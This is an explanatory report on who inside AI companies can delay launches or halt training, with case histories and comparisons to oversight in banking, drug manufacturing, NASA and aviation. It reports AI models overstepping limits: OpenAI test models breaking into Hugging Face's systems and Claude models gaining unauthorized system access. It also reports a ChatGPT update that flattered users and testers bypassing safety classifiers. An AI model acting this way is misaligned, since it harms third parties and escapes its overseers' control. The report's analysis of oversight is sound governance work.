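At OpenAI the testers would record the two successful attacks in the Safeguards Report, and the SAG could ask for further evaluation. It could also suggest launching on Thursday without the riskiest hacking functions, or only to customers whose identity the company has checked. If the restrictions hold, a limited launch is a good option because it gives the testers their two weeks and the product team its date. But the restrictions depend partly on the classifiers that the testers have just bypassed.

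If the chief executive refused any delay, the testers could report a possible breach through OpenAI's channel for raising concerns. The framework does not automatically send disputes between the SAG and the chief executive to the SSC. The SSC, a committee of part-time directors, might not hear about the dispute until after Thursday. It would then have to ask the company to withdraw a model that people were already using, which is much harder than asking for a delay.

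Google's testers would have a different source of leverage, the safety case. Until it is complete, the governance function has nothing adequate to approve, so the release is delayed by default. The function could still decide that the evidence was good enough, perhaps noting that a competitor's public model had the same abilities and worse protections. It could also let a small group of trusted outsiders use the model in the meantime without a full assessment.

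Under Meta's rules, the argument would be about whether to rate the risk High or Moderate. If the classifiers don't work, the risk is still High and Meta can't release the model. If two successful attacks in three days look like ordinary failures in a system that mostly works, the risk is Moderate and the launch goes ahead. The senior decision-makers decide which description applies, and the testers have no published way to appeal.

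Microsoft's testers would depend on the executive officers in the same way, unless OpenAI had made the model. In that case, under the 2023 arrangement, the joint board would have shown the two attacks to people at both companies. Anthropic's rules require the testers' criticism to go to the board and the trust along with the decision, so the directors would learn of the objection promptly and without having to ask, but only after the two executives had decided.

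## What happened when safety staff objected to a launch

Testers who ask for more time usually ask late, when much of the company has already planned around the launch date. Few such requests become public, and most of the known ones concern OpenAI. Outsiders learned of them from former employees, court testimony, or reviews the company published after something went wrong.

### Where the friction comes from

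Testing comes near the end of the schedule, so earlier delays shorten it. Suppose a company sets a launch for May 13 and expects to finish training on April 15, which leaves four weeks for tests. If training runs three weeks late, the testers have one week. By then the marketing staff have booked a presentation and customers know what is coming, so few people want to move the date, even though nobody decided that one week was enough. Testing earlier versions helps, but each round of training changes the model, so a result from April may no longer hold in May.

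Product staff also have evidence that looks stronger. Within days they can show how many people tried a new version, how long they stayed and how often they clicked the thumbs-up button. A tester may have six bad conversations and a guess about how often similar ones would occur. It is also easier to estimate what a delay costs the company than to measure the benefit of an accident it may have prevented.

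The engineer who can fix a fault often belongs to the group building the next version, so each fix slows that group down. A company that releases models every few months has no quiet period in which to catch up.

Competition makes it even harder for safety staff to delay a launch. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and a week's delay would have let Google go first. Managers can use a rival's upcoming release to argue against postponing almost any launch.

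### GPT-4 in India

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies he posted were authentic. The replies resembled those the journalist Kevin Roose and others got from Microsoft's new Bing the following February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

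The later argument was about which model Microsoft had tested in India. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the test did not involve GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. After the New Yorker published its 2026 profile of Altman, Microsoft confirmed that the test had involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online, which summarizes the profile. By this account, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board, the companies' joint panel for reviewing models before release. Altman did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's own board, and one director, Tasha McCauley, later heard about it informally. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

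Madhyamam Online also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from staff below the leadership.

Microsoft itself was running the Indian test, and nothing the companies have published gave the panel the power to stop it. Microsoft's 2023 statement that the panel had reviewed GPT-4 can still be true if the review came after the test, but the review was meant to come before.

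OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly with the new Bing, according to Lokmat Times, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft launched it in February 2023 anyway. Most Microsoft teams had no access to the model's code or weights, so they could add protections around the model but not retrain it.

### Did the joint panel have to be asked?

According to Keach Hagey's 2025 report in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that the panel had cleared three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the panel had cleared only one.

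Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety panel (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and alleged that Altman had released Turbo with no safety review. According to the Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, told the court that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. But Schizer based his opinion on facts Molo had asked him to assume. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misinformed her, but it does not show that the model was released without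 a safety review.

Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify firing him (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy, though he admitted to lying occasionally (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn away from its charitable origins, so the verdict did not settle what Altman had said about the panel.

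The trial also covered the launch of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released it "without any semblance of board communication". Her account calls for caution because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But McCauley, who has no such tie, testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and Toner had said much the same on a podcast in 2024. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when the board raised a worry. OpenAI did not respond to those remarks.

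The directors had more power than any safety team because they could dismiss the chief executive, as they did in November 2023. However, they could not use that power to delay a launch they had not heard about.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by company leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. All three spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

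A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the paper a more favorable account, saying that one week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had expected the time pressure. In April this person had spoken to Murati and other leaders, who agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lining up human evaluators in several cities. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

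OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The company had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them, and it promised more time in future. It also said in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked on versions of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. That answers a charge of not testing at all, but not the complaint about the preparedness tests, which staff squeezed into a week at the end.

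Staff objected that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought when it tested GPT-4o. Employees had expected the model to pass, and nobody has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic danger. The testers had only advisory power, so they could not insist on a second week of testing.

The fallback plan probably gave safety staff more influence than an objection in May would have. With a tested version in reserve, a bad result would not have delayed the launch, so managers had less reason to resist one. The plan was much less useful against an ambiguous result, which takes time to interpret.

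The preparedness team member concluded, "Let's not do it again." In April 2025, though, the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's newer models sometimes had only days to test them, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests.

### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after that report, on April 25, 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's own review, published on May 2, is the best evidence about any of these launches, because the company had little reason to invent a story that made it look careless.

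According to the review, the automated tests looked good before the launch, as did a trial in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test that specifically measured flattery. It launched because of the users' positive response and later described this as "the wrong call".

The favorable numbers were weak evidence on this point, because a model that flatters people is likely to score well in a trial that measures their approval. Of the people involved, only the testers judged the answers by something other than whether they enjoyed them.

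OpenAI's safety framework didn't help them either, since it had dropped persuasion ten days before the launch. Flattery and persuasion are different problems, but both concern what a model does to its user. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An outside safety researcher thought dropping persuasion was reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to test for before release. The update suggests the researcher was right about the difficulty, but it also shows the risk of leaving such problems to ordinary product decisions, which lean toward whatever the company can measure.

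OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the quantitative results are good, and to give more weight to testers who evaluate the model by talking to it. That would give testers considerably more influence, but the company's leaders still decide which concerns are serious enough to block a launch.

### Launches that companies held back

In July 2025 OpenAI was days from the planned release of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and retrain. On July 11 Altman postponed the release for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

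The model came out on August 5, about three weeks late. Before the release, OpenAI's staff simulated a well-funded attacker by retraining the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold. This account comes entirely from OpenAI. Nobody has said publicly that safety staff objected to the July date, so either they or the executives may have initiated the delay.

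According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, so that they could repair such flaws first. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, judged the restriction justified because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

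A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had found the catastrophic risk low in every category it assessed, including biological weapons and misaligned models. The tests gave Anthropic a strong reason to limit the release, but no rule required it to. The card does not record whether anyone inside the company argued for a wider release.

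Because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic could also end it when it chose. On June 9, nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Goldman (2026) noted that this came just over a week after the company filed confidentially for its stock market listing. Anthropic said it was confident in its new guardrails. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive, but Anthropic could also plausibly have built better safeguards in a few weeks, and both could easily have contributed to the decision.

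Anthropic also covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research at launch, but backed away from this policy within a day. Fortune (2026) attributes the reversal to criticism of how quietly the company had downgraded users' requests.

In October 2025, Altman announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. When OpenAI briefed its advisory board on wellbeing in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the age checks, which were making errors. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI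 shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

The advisers had no power to block adult mode, and their unanimous vote did not end the project. OpenAI also abandoned its video app Sora that week, so it may have dropped adult mode partly because it was cutting side projects more broadly. Outsiders can't tell how much the advisers influenced the decision and how much investors did.

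### Who made the difference

None of these cases shows safety staff stopping a launch that the chief executive was determined to make. Where a company held back, its executives either agreed with the testers or had other reasons to wait. These outcomes are consistent with the written procedures.

Safety staff still had influence, but executives responded to some kinds of evidence more than others. Anthropic's testers had working attacks on real software, while OpenAI's testers in April 2025 had a feeling about the model's tone. Testers are much more likely to get a launch delayed when they can demonstrate the problem, which is harder for harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence.

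The executives were also more cautious when they could not undo a mistake. OpenAI can withdraw a ChatGPT update within days, but it can't recall a file that people have downloaded, and Anthropic could not have undone an attack on a hospital's computers. It is sensible to save delays for launches that can't be reversed, but this works badly when people are hurt before the company notices the problem, or when a product could be withdrawn in principle but is too popular to withdraw.

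Outside pressure sometimes favored caution and sometimes worked against it. Investors' doubts helped stop adult mode, and publicity probably encouraged OpenAI to promise more time after GPT-4o. Users' criticism helped loosen a restriction on Fable 5. Customers and investors mostly want products that work and don't embarrass anyone, and safety staff sometimes want the same things.

These cases are a poor sample of what happens inside AI companies. When a tester persuades an engineer to spend two more days on a filter, journalists don't hear about it. Staff who lose an argument are more likely to call a reporter, so leaks make safety teams seem to lose more often than they do.

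Company announcements are skewed the other way, because a firm that withholds a model for being too good at hacking also advertises how good it is. In June 2025, Altman postponed the open-weight model because of what he called an unexpected and "quite amazing" result from the research team. A month later he postponed it again, citing safety. Outsiders could verify neither reason, and a company with a late product has an incentive to give whichever explanation sounds better.

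Companies can also change their account of a delay years later. In March 2025 OpenAI published a post on its approach to safety that attributed its cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019 to an older way of thinking about AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company was rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". He argued that OpenAI had released the model in stages and learned from each one, which was the approach it now recommended.

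## Who can stop a training run or internal use

The power to delay a launch can't prevent damage that a model does before its launch, or damage from a model the company never plans to launch. Developers let unfinished models run code and use tools during training. They test models with some safeguards switched off to learn the worst the models can do, and their staff may work with a model for months before any customer has access to it.

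The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking internal cybersecurity tests. A research model built only for internal use did most of the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's release procedure covers only models the company plans to release, so it would not have applied to this one. Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic and Meta reported similar behavior in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

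The conditions for halting development in safety frameworks, where they exist, mostly depend on how capable a model is. They are little help when a model below the capability threshold starts to misbehave at night and only the on-call staff are there to notice.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from July 2026, argues that delaying a model's release achieves little unless the company also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. Such a delay stops customers from misusing the model, but if the company's researchers keep using it to build the next model, that model arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

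### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw models in training do things that their restrictions should have prevented. The Next Web reports that an alert went off in June but did not stop the evaluation. On July 4 an internal service failed, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

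The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They treated and fixed it as a security problem, then let the same kind of tests restart. The models broke into Hugging Face within a week. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an OpenAI alert led staff to the cause. OpenAI connected the two on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, about eight weeks after its team had seen the first signs.

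OpenAI concluded that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, independently investigated the models' alignment, but OpenAI provided the account of which staff knew what.

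Both groups may have had a sensible explanation for what they saw, since odd behavior during training and service failures are both common. Someone had to connect the two, which is the main argument for a central safety team. The reported breakup of Preparedness at the end of July came too late to explain this failure, but it left fewer people whose whole job was to make such connections.

### The new rules for stopping and restarting

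OpenAI has since strengthened its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it says now has clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The power to approve a restart matters as much as the power to stop a run, because in July the tests had already been interrupted once. Whoever decides on a restart needs to know about the May observations as well as the July repairs.

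OpenAI staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, but this rule applies only to the monitoring system's most severe alerts. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity, so under these time limits a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection. OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down the worst cases automatically.

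The 30-minute rule gives OpenAI's safety staff the clearest power over training that the company has described for them. It also protects the on-call engineer, who can cite the rule after stopping an expensive run over a false alarm instead of having to defend the cost.

The announcement does not specify who can stop or restart a run, or what happens if the research team calls an alert false and the safety team disagrees. Since the July reorganization, both teams have reported to the same executives, who also have a training schedule to keep. The limit also depends on an automated alert. In May the warning came from people, so a similar case would fall under the new escalation rules, and someone would still have to recognize that an oddity was worth escalating.

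Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the models misbehaved. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and receives scores) and all tests that involve tools. For models of Astra's class, it also requires monitoring of any use with tools.

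OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably too optimistic for the next incident, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this one.

### Who paused Astra

That summer, after the incident, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, where it remained on August 26. Smaller training runs and tests continued so that staff could check the safeguards and look for more evidence of alignment.

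Astra was paused for a separate reason: the August 7 finding about the model's hacking ability triggered OpenAI's strictest security requirements. Some training runs and tests already met them, but on August 18 a significant number did not and remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI released Astra sixteen days later, so it finished the model that summer and held back only its largest run.

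The newsletter issue *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* described the training pause as the first in OpenAI's ten-year history. The company's earlier delays, such as those for GPT-2 and GPT-4, had held up releases, not training.

OpenAI uses "we" in its own accounts and does not name who made these decisions. Sam Altman is the only person publicly tied to them. By July 30 he had said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also announced the August measures. The directors on the Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the incident, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026), but OpenAI has not said that they ordered any pause.

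The two-week pause therefore looks like a decision by the chief executive or people close to him. OpenAI described it as time it wanted to take and cited no rule requiring it. Safety staff probably had more influence over the Astra pause, because it followed from a finding under the Preparedness Framework. That influence falls short of a right to stop a run, because the company's leaders decide when the safeguards are good enough.

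OpenAI wants more evidence of alignment before it goes ahead with the large run, but has published no standard that the evidence must meet. Setting one would be hard. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as amended six days after the model's release, that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios doubted that companies would keep choosing to do so for long under market pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing"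 instead of ad hoc decisions.

In September, OpenAI also decided against releasing a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Holding back the launch did not require the company to stop any training.

### Anthropic's summer pause and its review of internal models

On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described the company's response.

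Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Outside testers now have to meet certain requirements before they run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards.

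Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave pretraining researchers security and safeguards tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This condition is harder to get around than a fixed return date, because a manager who wants the engineers back has to show that the work is done. Anthropic did not say who judged whether teams had met the criteria, or who had ordered the pauses. Axios noted that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause for safety reasons as long as its guardrails held.

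On paper, Anthropic gives a safety officer more authority over training and internal use than OpenAI does. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve plans with each Risk Report, and those plans include use by Anthropic's own staff. But the reports come months apart, and a new model can enter internal use at any time.

The policy sets a 30-day deadline to close that gap. According to the text quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that it already has a model in internal use that the reports must cover. Anthropic may well examine a model before its staff start using it, but the deadline allows it to publish the assessment afterward. The post also argues that Anthropic failed to meet a related duty to discuss the risks of Mythos.

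Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which the company meant to keep for internal use, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A procedure tied to launches would have left that model out. But the report described the situation as of July 15, so outsiders learned of the model only weeks afterward. Amodei has since proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training or internal use of a new frontier model.

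### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced three further measures. The first concerns pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next model | Other research | January at the earliest |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | The same research with older models | 14 days after training |
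| Halt to general release | General release of new frontier models | Internal use | When Anthropic's filters against misuse improve |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is an experiment and lasts at least six weeks. Amodei gave the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", a phrase also reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the halt to releases as a way to let safety measures keep up with development.

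None of the three appears to come from a safety team using its own authority. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on the delay, without saying who took part. Anthropic's finding earlier in November that it had met its threshold for automated research may have influenced the decision, but did not require it. Anthropic delayed the run unilaterally, nine months after it dropped its old promise in February. At that time Jared Kaplan, the last person the company is known to have named as Responsible Scaling Officer, told Firstpost's readers, in a quote it published, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

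The effect of the delay is disputed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because other research continues during the six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because rivals may gain six weeks on Anthropic while the date on which some company first builds a dangerous model hardly changes.

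The 14-day wait could matter more, because it repeats with every new model. If Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more research, the same forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result is not independent support.

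Researchers lose little during the wait, since they can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks the offer is far too small. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

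These forecasts estimate how long the measures would delay capabilities, but Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. Even a three-day delay could help a lot if it kept thieves from copying the weights, while six weeks would help little if the engineers had not finished their work by then. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay will help. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another thought that someone inside would expose a sham. Evaluators with access to the company's training plans could check more reliably.

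Amodei has said that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The Responsible Scaling Officer could also withhold approval if they thought the security work was unfinished. If that held up the run, it would be the first publicly known case of someone in a safety role stopping a major training run that the chief executive wanted to start.

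## Designs for independent oversight and their precedents in other industries

In some industries, safety staff routinely stop work that their managers want to go ahead. When a quality manager at a drug factory rejects a batch, for example, the company cannot legally sell it. Banking, drug manufacturing, spaceflight and aviation each protect the people who check risky work in a different way, and each design has failed at least once.

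### A bank's chief risk officer

The Federal Reserve requires US bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. Under section 252.33 of Title 12 of the federal regulations, this officer oversees the limits on how much risk the company may take, checks whether its businesses stay within them, and reports weaknesses and emerging dangers. The officer must report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee of the board.

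The rule does not let the officer veto a particular loan or trade. The officer's influence comes from access to the board, since a chief executive who ignores a warning knows that the directors will hear it too. The company must set the officer's pay in a way consistent with objective judgments about risk. The committee's chair must be a director who has not worked for the company in the past three years, and the committee must hear from the officer at least quarterly.

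Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. It exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk, and according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, managers responded by changing their model's assumption about how long customers would leave deposits in the bank, which eliminated the breach on paper. The bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. Government supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

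AI companies could fail in similar ways. OpenAI's top preparedness job was also vacant for most of a year, and a company can change the assumptions behind the thresholds in its safety framework.

### A drug plant's quality unit

Section 211.22 of Title 21 requires every company making drugs for the US market to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products. The unit must have adequate laboratories. It also approves procedures that affect a drug's strength and purity, and it can read production records to check that any errors were fully investigated.

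At a drug manufacturer, a finished batch stays in storage while the quality control unit tests samples against written specifications and reviews the production records. If a production step ran too hot, someone has to explain why before the unit will sign. Under U.S. federal law, a drug made in violation of manufacturing rules counts as adulterated even if the pills themselves are fine, so a company that ships without the signature risks prosecution. Because no batch ships until the unit approves it, the unit can hold one up without having to persuade anyone.

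This is the strongest power in any of the four designs, but the rule covers independence in less detail than the banking rule does, and it doesn't specify whom the head of the unit reports to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends keeping quality staff separate from production, and its inspectors can examine a plant's records.

Quality staff can also take part in the wrongdoing. In 2005 Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled its products after problems with its test data were discovered. FDA inspectors found that chemists had replaced failing results with passing ones, and that the quality unit had released batches without reviewing the underlying electronic data. Four former employees, including the vice president who had run quality control, later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

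### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The board that investigated the accident found that the shuttle program controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them, and that safety staff got their funding from the programs they were checking.

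The board recommended an independent authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would own the requirements, decide on every waiver and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up such a system under its chief engineer in 2005 but replaced it with a looser one the following year. Engineering, safety and medical staff now have chains of command separate from those of program managers. Someone who disagrees with a decision can appeal up both chains as far as the head of the agency. During the appeal, the program manager may go ahead at risk but must inform the next level up.

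In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off around some brackets on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. Griffin may well have been right, but the two officials' authority was not enough to hold up a launch that the administrator wanted. Their votes did put the disagreement on record before the launch.

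### Boeing's certifying engineers

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorize a manufacturer's employees to certify aircraft on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers and deal with them directly. Under an arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and supervised the engineers. They had a regulator's power to decide whether a part of an aircraft met the rules, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions.

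In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, software relying on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the certifying staff who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that several certifying staff had not told the FAA about a simulator test they knew of, in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the result catastrophic.

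In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say over which aircraft company employees act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. AI safety staff have neither protection. Because they don't act for a regulator, an AI company can shape their jobs more freely than Boeing could shape the jobs of employees who acted for the FAA.

### The three lines of defense

Many large companies divide risk management into three functions, which auditors call the three lines of defense. Risk owners are the managers whose work creates the risk. Risk overseers, such as a risk or compliance department, set limits and check that the owners keep to them. Internal auditors examine both and report directly to the board.

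OpenAI's 30-minute limit for answering severe monitoring alerts shows how independent auditing could work at an AI company. The researchers running the models are responsible for the risk and have to respond to the alerts. Safety and security staff write the rule and review the alerts. An auditor would take a hundred old alerts from the logs, count how many times the researchers stopped within the limit, and report the number to the directors. The auditor would need access to the logs and a boss outside both groups, but no special insight into AI.

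Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023). He thinks it could reveal risks that nobody covers, make existing safety practices more effective and help boards oversee management. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), he argues that AI models can develop dangerous abilities without anyone noticing and that AI companies do not seem to follow good practice in managing risk. Auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate view of the danger and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that internal audit may not be enough but considers it an obvious first step.

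The plan by Gomez and colleagues for an internal chief auditor follows from the same idea. The auditor would hire outside specialists because few people can both audit a bank-style control system and judge a test for biological weapons.

There is little evidence that the three lines of defense model prevents disasters. Silicon Valley Bank had an internal audit department, but its supervisors found it ineffective in 2022, the year before the bank failed. The model also assumes that a company can distinguish the people who create a risk from the people who check it. At AI companies the same people often do both. The researchers who trained InstructGPT developed a safety technique and used it to change the product, so an auditor could put them in either group.

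### OpenAI's three lines

| Function | Who performs it at OpenAI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the risk | Research, training and product groups | Published names of the people who accept a particular risk |
| Overseeing it | Staff under the head of safety, the security team and the Safety Advisory Group | A chain of managers separate from research |
| Auditing both | Outside assessors, in part | An auditor with access to both groups who answers to the board |

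The biggest gap is in oversight. Since July 2026 the staff who check models have reported to the executive who runs research, so that executive settles disputes between owners and overseers. The Safety Advisory Group is a partial exception because it sends its recommendations to the company's top leaders, but those leaders appoint its members.

OpenAI's release procedure gives no role to an internal auditor. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, would naturally receive an audit, but it has no known staff to carry one out. The assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce come closest to being internal auditors, but they examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not questions such as whether executives overrule their advisers or keep their promises on computing power.

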